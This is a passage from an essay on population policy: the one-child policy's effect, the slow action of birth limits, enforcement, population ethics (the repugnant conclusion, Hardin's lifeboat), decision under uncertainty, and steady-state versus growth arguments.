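Differences in fines allow a rough check on how many births the one-child limits prevented. Goodkind reports that couples in areas with fines twice as high as elsewhere had 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children. Chinese women had about 700 million babies between 1980 and 2015, roughly two each. If the limits reduced that by 0.35 per woman, they prevented about 120 million births. The true effect could be larger, since the comparison is between high and low fines rather than between fines and none. So compulsion since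 1970 probably did make China's population hundreds of millions smaller, but most of the reduction that people credit to the one-child rule came from the earlier campaign and from rising incomes and education. Families also became small in South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam, with far less force.

China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, but births still fell from 10.62 million in 2021 to 7.92 million in 2025, when 11.31 million people died (Global Times, *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines*, 2026). The government now pays parents 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three, and more than 25 million children had received the money for 2026 by August (Xinhua, *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services*, 2026). It has also ended tax breaks on contraceptives. China would probably have very small families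 today even without its one-child policy, because birth rates have fallen nearly as low or lower in neighbouring countries that never had one. This is a reason to doubt Tangermann's claim, in *China Has Screwed Up Really, Really Badly* (2026), that the policy is to blame for the shortage of births.

### How soon fewer births reduce demand

Birth limits act slowly, because most of the people who will use resources over the next few decades are already alive. If every woman had only one child from today, births would fall from about 130 million a year to about 60 million, which adds up to 1.8 billion over thirty years. About 2.2 billion people would die in the same period, mostly of old age, so the population would fall only from 8.3 billion to about 7.9 billion. Without the limit, it would be between 9 and 9.7 billion, depending on the forecast. Even this drastic limit would therefore leave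 the population only an eighth to a fifth smaller than it would otherwise be. If technology cut resource use per person by 2% a year, that use would fall by 45% over the same thirty years.

Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, reached the same conclusion with a more detailed model. A rapid shift to one child per woman worldwide would leave about as many people in 2100 as in 2014. Even if a catastrophe killed two billion people within five years in the middle of this century, there would be about 8.5 billion people in 2100. They expected faster results from policies and technologies that reduce consumption. But Bradshaw, who later led a study estimating that 2.5 billion people is sustainable, also wanted fewer births.

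In *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, the economist Kevin Kuruc (2026) describes a simulation in which every country with fertility below replacement immediately returns to it. World population is 17% larger in 2100 than it would otherwise have been, but the planet is less than 0.1°C warmer even in 2200. The simulation assumes nearly 3.5°C of warming by 2100, so this small difference does not depend on emissions stopping soon. If people kept emitting heavily throughout the next century, the extra births could add a third of a degree, but the world would already be six degrees warmer.

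Kuruc also calculates how much incomes would rise if fewer people shared the same natural resources. Over the past fifty years, the owners of land and minerals have received between 2.5% and 7.5% of the world's income. They would receive a larger share if scarcity of these resources were the main obstacle to prosperity, because buyers would bid up the prices. If the share is 5%, a population 1% smaller would have incomes about 0.05% higher. By the same formula, halving the population would raise incomes by only 3.5%.

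A smaller population would also have fewer people to share fixed costs. A sea wall costs the same whether a hundred million taxpayers or a billion pay for it, and so does removing a given amount of carbon dioxide already in the air. Kuruc adds that overfishing and similar problems need rules on resource use. Small bands of hunters drove many large mammals to extinction, while some very populous countries have cleaned up their air and rivers.

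Kuruc's calculation of incomes relies on prices, so it leaves out the value of things nobody pays for, such as a stable climate or a wild species. The owners' share would also rise above 5% if population kept growing. In a crowded farming economy, landowners may take a third of output, and halving the population would then raise incomes by about a quarter. Kuruc warns against applying his argument to populations much larger than today's.

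Those who want fewer births reply that population limits should start early because they work slowly. Cafaro's *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, which borrows its title from Bradshaw and Brook, adds that nothing else is a quick fix either. According to a HuffPost article, even steep cuts in fossil fuel emissions would likewise barely affect temperatures for two or three decades. Bradshaw and Brook accept that lower fertility could mean hundreds of millions fewer people to feed by mid-century.

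Their case is stronger for wildlife than for climate. People may stop burning coal within decades, but they will still need farmland, and an extinct species cannot return when the population falls. Bradshaw and Brook expect the places richest in species to come under the greatest pressure in Africa and South Asia, where populations are still growing. *Circling the drain* calls for lower birth rates, especially among the wealthy and middle classes, because their children will consume the most. These groups already have the fewest children, so further reductions among them would be small.

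Fertility's effect on population size also grows with time. After 200 years of steady change, a population with 1.5 children per woman would be about a ninth the size of one with 2.1. Birth limits are therefore a poor answer to problems that must be solved by 2050, but over several centuries fertility is likely to be the largest influence on total demand.

### A limit that binds everyone

To hold population steady indefinitely, a limit has to apply to every group that would otherwise keep growing, because even a tiny group that escaped it would eventually become as large as the rest of the population. The table shows how long this would take if the rest of the population stayed constant.

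| Share of people who escape the limit | Years to equal the rest, growing 1% a year | Years to equal the rest, growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | 310 |
| 1 in a million | 1,380 | 460 |
| One couple in 8.3 billion people | 2,210 | 740 |

At 1% annual growth, making enforcement a hundred times stricter adds only about 460 years, the same delay as multiplying the food supply by a hundred. But a government that still exists and is still willing to act can notice a growing minority and respond centuries before it becomes large.

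No government has maintained compulsory limits for nearly that long. China's lasted about 45 years. The ruling party had officials in every village, but it still had to grant exemptions, and parents and local officials hid births. A worldwide limit would need either a world government or a treaty that every country kept, with inspectors able to count births in each one. An institution that powerful could do great harm in other ways, and Hardin's question about who would watch the officials has no better answer worldwide.

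Hardin did not want a world government. In 1998 he argued that because most social experiments fail, humanity should stay divided into many nations, each trying its own methods and leaving the others alone. He wanted to discourage talk of universal human rights, because he expected that any successful limit would involve measures that other countries would condemn. He thought that generous countries would have to restrict immigration. Under this arrangement, a nation that failed to limit births would become crowded and poor inside its own borders. Its neighbours could stay comfortable only if they kept its people out and could defend themselves against its larger population, perhaps for thousands of years.

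A government could also limit resources instead of births. If each family or nation had a fixed share of land and energy that nobody could take away, those that grew would have less per person, and others would lose nothing. This would remove the shared resource on which Hardin's argument depends. But children would suffer for their parents' decisions, and if society helped them, others would again bear part of the burden. Slower-growing groups would also become a shrinking minority, and society would have to protect their shares from everyone else.

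Distance makes enforcement between stars much harder. If a colony 100 light years away broke the limit, the news would take a century to reach Earth, and an order to stop would take another century to get back. By then, at 1% annual growth, the colony would have more than seven times as many people. Ships sent to enforce the order would arrive even later. Each colony would have to police itself and pass the limit on to the colonies it founded. Any colony that dropped the limit could send out more settlers than the others and claim more of the empty systems.

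Once people had settled every star system within reach, a colony that ignored the population limit would mostly crowd itself, because few of its people could afford to travel to another star. Other colonies could limit their own populations and stay rich without an interstellar government, as long as they could turn away the few ships that arrived.

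## The value of extra lives and the cost of choosing wrongly

Two people who accept the same figures about energy, birth rates and the speed of light can still disagree about whether to limit births. One may believe that more good lives make the world better, while the other thinks nothing is lost when people have small families. They may also fear different mistakes. Someone who worries most about famine may accept limits that could prove unnecessary, while someone who worries most about forced abortions may accept some risk of famine.

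### Total and average welfare

Philosophers often compare populations by giving each life a score for how well it goes, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On the total view, the best population is the one with the highest total score, and on the average view, the one with the highest average score.

| Population | Score of each life | Total |
|---|---|---|
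| 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion |
| 15 billion | 60 | 900 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 billion |

The second population is better than the first on the total view, because the extra 5 billion lives outweigh what everyone else loses, but worse on the average view. The third population is about as large as de Wit thought the land could feed, and its members' lives are barely worth living. It comes first on the total view and last on the average view.

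The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this result of the total view the repugnant conclusion. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), it holds that for any population of at least ten billion very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. If each of those lives scored 0.01, slightly more than 80 trillion of them would outweigh the first population in the table.

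The average view avoids this conclusion, but it implies that adding a billion people with excellent lives scoring 70 to the first population would make the world worse, because the average would fall. It also implies that if everyone scored −80, adding a billion people in slightly less agony would make the world better. Parfit also objected that if the average includes everyone who has ever lived, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

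An encyclopedia article, *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), lists other ways to avoid that conclusion, such as giving each additional person less weight than the last. Some philosophers count a new life as an improvement only if its score is above a threshold. If the threshold is 10, each of the trillion people, whose lives score 1, counts as −9, so their world ranks last. But the same threshold implies that adding a child whose life scores 5, and who is glad to be alive, makes the world worse.

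Budolfson and Spears (2022) note in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that, according to formal proofs, avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires giving up some other plausible principle. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the problem arises for any moral theory that gives weight to welfare, so rejecting utilitarianism doesn't help much.

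### Whose lives should not have been led

The Transhumanist FAQ challenges people who deplore overpopulation to say whose lives should not have been led. This is hard to answer, because anyone they named would probably be glad to have lived. But one could put the same question to a couple who stopped at two children, and few people think they wronged the third child they never had. Someone can want fewer births in future without wishing that anyone now alive had never existed.

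Robin Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes disagreed about the value of extra lives in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hanson said that creating someone with a life worth living is a good deed, and that he is grateful to those who created him. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights, and that society should make future people as happy as possible but has no duty to bring them into existence.

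### Hanson's defence of lives at subsistence

People at subsistence do not necessarily have lives barely worth living. The income at which births equal deaths may be well above or below the one at which a life stops being worth living. The difference matters a great deal on the total view. Suppose N people share a fixed total income R equally, each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, and a life scores zero at income z. Total welfare is then

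W = N · ln(R / (N·z))

For a fixed world income, total wellbeing is greatest when each person's income is e times z, or about 2.7z, where z is the income at which a life adds nothing to the total. If z is the subsistence income, the total view favours stopping growth when average income falls to about 2.7 times subsistence. Average income is now about twenty times subsistence, so the best population would be about 61 billion. But if z is less than about a third of the subsistence income, the total view favours growth all the way to subsistence.

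Hanson believes that lives at subsistence can be well worth living, and says the repugnant conclusion has never seemed repugnant to him. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), he imagined digital minds that copy themselves until their wages are very low. He argued that they would "prefer many poorer copies to a single richer copy", much as parents give up money and leisure to have children. In the debate with Hughes, he guessed that these minds might earn $1 a year, and that regulation could raise this to $10 at most. If total wages stayed the same, only a tenth as many minds could exist at $10 each. Hanson thought this loss should count against the regulation, though it need not settle the matter.

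Hughes wanted limits on copying, and laws reserving some of each mind's computing time for its own use. He also cited Bostrom's scenario in which those who give up everything that makes life meaningful outcompete the rest. This is a serious objection to Hanson, since competition would favour minds willing to work for very little, whether or not they enjoyed their lives. Bayesian Investor's *Turning the Repugnant Conclusion Into Utopia* (2009) suggests designing minds to be very happy with very few resources. That would remove the objection, but such happiness would survive competition only if it did not make the minds less productive.

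Evidence from poor people today is mixed. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* by describing a taxi ride through a crowded part of Delhi that had horrified him. Julian Simon complained that Ehrlich had left out people laughing, loving and being tender to their children. An article on Econlib argues that visitors used to high incomes are more disturbed by poverty than poor people are by one another's, and so undervalue population growth. But Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that poor people do not share the romantic view of life on very little. Both can be true, because a life can be much worse than a rich person's and still be well worth living. Surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 do not identify the score at which a life stops being worth living.

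### Hardin's lifeboat

Garrett Hardin thought saving lives could make the future worse. In *Living on a Lifeboat* (Hardin, 1974), he compared each rich country to a boat with 50 people aboard and room for 60, while 100 others swim alongside. If the passengers take everyone in, the boat sinks and all 150 drown. If they take ten, they lose the spare room that protects them against crop disease or bad weather, and must still choose which ten. He recommended admitting nobody. He granted that this was unjust, and told any passenger who felt guilty to give up their own place.

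Hardin made a similar argument against an international food bank. He argued that when a country outgrows its harvests, famine reduces its population to what the land can support, unless outside help lets the population keep growing and makes the next emergency larger. He concluded that every life saved in a poor country "diminishes the quality of life" for later generations.

His forecasts were poor. He wrote that world population growth showed no sign of slowing, but it had already peaked. He expected India to have 1.2 billion people by 2001, but that year's census counted 1.03 billion. Indians also now live about twenty years longer than when he wrote. He imagined the United States sharing its resources with seven poorer countries whose combined population of 210 million was growing by 3.3% a year. At that rate, those countries would now have about 1.2 billion people, but they have just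 under 600 million.

Hardin's lifeboat comparison also treats the boat's capacity as fixed, although immigrants grow food, build houses and sometimes invent things. It is also hard to say whom his policy would protect. A policy that changes how many children people have also changes which children they have, so most people in a crowded future would never have existed in an emptier one. If their lives are worth living, the policy that led to the crowding did not harm them. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Hardin would have to argue that a smaller and better-off population is better in itself, which is close to the average view. Even then, he would be letting living people starve for the sake of people who do not yet exist, which is much harder to defend than offering contraception.

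### Reproductive freedom and other species

In 1968 a United Nations conference in Tehran declared that parents have a basic right to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have. This right counts against forced sterilisation, even where fewer births would benefit everyone. It also counts against demanding that couples keep having children as long as each new life adds more welfare than it takes from others, which the total view might otherwise support. Hughes accepts reproductive rights but says that society must balance them against other rights, such as the right to life. On that view, a tax on large families is easier to justify than a forced abortion, and both require strong evidence of harm.

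The scores in the table also leave out animals. Farmers slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for each person. If those animals' lives contain more suffering than enjoyment, an additional meat-eater may lower the world's total welfare even if that person has a very good life. Wild species also lose their habitat. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that wild animals make up only about 4% of the weight of all the world's mammals, while people and livestock make up the rest. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, cites the philosopher Paul Taylor, who wrote that humanity's extinction would probably be good for other living things.

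This is a strong objection to a larger population that eats and farms as people do now. It would be weaker if people ate little meat and needed less land, and it hardly applies to settlers on lifeless asteroids.

### Four possible outcomes

Nobody knows how far technology can go, so people have to choose without knowing which mistake they are making.

| | Technology keeps pace | Technology falls behind |
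|---|---|---|
| No limit on births | A larger population lives well | Overshoot leads to hunger, ruined land and extinct species |
| Births limited | People lose freedom and possible children for nothing | People lose freedom but avoid the worst damage |

Suppose that limiting births costs C, and that if technology falls behind, the limit prevents damage worth D. If p is the probability that technology falls behind, the limit is worthwhile when

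p > C / D

If overshoot would do ten times as much harm as the limit, the limit is justified when the probability of overshoot is above 10%. But someone who holds the total view will also count all the good lives that the limit prevents as part of its harm. If that raises the limit's harm to 80% of overshoot's, the probability has to exceed 80%. If two people both put the probability at 50%, the one who holds the total view would then reject the limit and the other would accept it.

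The ecological economist Robert Costanza drew up a similar table in 1989 for environmental policy in general. He called the result a disaster if people trusted technology and were wrong, and moderate if they were cautious unnecessarily. He therefore recommended caution, because its worst outcome was less bad. This reasoning works well for a limit on pollution, which might cost people some income. A needless limit on births can do much more harm, and its worst outcome could be a population that never stops shrinking.

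Each mistake causes some losses that can be reversed and some that cannot. If population overshoots but the land stays fertile, people can reduce their numbers over a few generations by having smaller families. But a centimetre of soil can take a century or more to form, and extinct species do not return. If people limit births needlessly, later generations can have more children, though very low fertility may be hard to reverse. But women cannot regain the years in which they could have had a child, and the particular people who would have been born will never exist.

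Overshoot can also prevent lives. Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people indefinitely, or 15 billion for a century and then only 5 billion because they had ruined so much land. Over 1,000 years, the first choice allows 10 trillion years of human life and the second only 6 trillion. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible may therefore have good reason to limit births now.

### Daly's steady state and the case for growth

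The American economist Herman Daly made this argument for restraint. He agreed that more people are better than fewer, as long as they do not all live at once. In *Steady-State Economics* (1977) he proposed keeping the population and the stock of physical goods constant, at a level sufficient for a good life. Maintaining them would use as little material and energy as possible, while knowledge and the quality of goods could keep improving. Governments would auction limited rights to extract resources, set upper and lower limits on income, and issue tradable birth licences like Boulding's.

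Daly thought that people who trusted technology had little to fear from limits on extraction, because the limits would make resources expensive and so encourage the inventions they expected. This is a good reply to Simon about copper or oil, since Simon also believed that high prices lead to discoveries. It does not work for birth licences, because in Simon's theory people make the discoveries, and the licences would reduce the number of people.

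Econlib's *For Natalism* (2013) adds that a larger population increases the demand for inventions as well as the supply. If a castaway in a group of seven spends a year on an idea worth $1 to each member, himself included, he earns $7 and would do better to pick coconuts. With a billion customers, the same idea could earn a billion dollars. But customers need money to spare, so extra people add little to the demand for new inventions if population growth has brought everyone down to subsistence.

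*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes a much larger case for growth. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement is delayed. Digital minds would raise the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second. This case for growth depends on all those lives being worth living, and on each life counting equally whenever it is lived and however many others there are.

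Bostrom argues that developing technology safely matters far more than developing it as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste at most about 1% of the time available. Reducing the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent failure, by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a century of birth limits that delayed settlement by a century would be worthwhile if it reduced that risk by more than one in ten million.

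The calculation could just as easily count against the limits. If they required a world government, even a very small increase in the risk of permanent tyranny would outweigh their benefit. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson worries that rich people may settle for a comfortable "sustainable" stability and then find it hard to restart growth. If growth never restarted, nearly all the future value in Bostrom's calculation could be lost, whereas a temporary pause would lose little of it.

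Bostrom reaches a different answer for people who care only about those who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction would still be terrible, but so would a delay that left these people to die of old age before medicine could prevent it. Anyone who holds this view would have to balance safety against speed. This is a reason to hurry medical research, but it gives little support to having more children.

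### When to wait for evidence

People do not have to decide about every limit now. The table shows how much time would remain if they waited fifty years for better evidence while population grew by 1% a year.

| Limit | Years until people reach it | Years left after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of soil, species and a stable climate | Already under way | None |
| One degree of waste heat, at 10,000 watts per person | 300 | 250 |
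| All the Sun's energy | 3,060 | 3,010 |
| The stars within the light-speed limit | 4,360 | 4,310 |

A population that has grown by 1% a year for a long time grows by roughly another 30% through momentum after families shrink to replacement size. Stopping growth comfortably therefore takes several decades, or perhaps a century if people first have to be persuaded. That still leaves nearly 3,000 years to decide what to do about the limit set by the Sun's energy. After fifty more years of birth records, researchers would also know whether low fertility lasts, which could make limiting population unnecessary. Forcing people to have fewer children today because of a limit thousands of years away would certainly cause harm and bring almost no benefit.

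Waiting does much more harm in the first row, because each year's delay leaves less to save. But birth limits take decades to reduce demand, so the urgent measures are those that act sooner, such as protecting forests, taxing carbon and helping farmers keep their soil. Voluntary family planning is also worth starting early, since it helps the women who want it even if technology later proves able to support many more people.

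People may need to set limits on population growth long before resources run out. Digital minds could multiply within months, so any rules on copying them would have to exist before the growth began. Rules on interstellar settlement would have to exist before launch, because nobody can recall a ship after its crew has founded an independent colony. The Sun's energy might last for thousands of years after the first launch, but people on Earth would have lost their best chance to influence how that colony grew.
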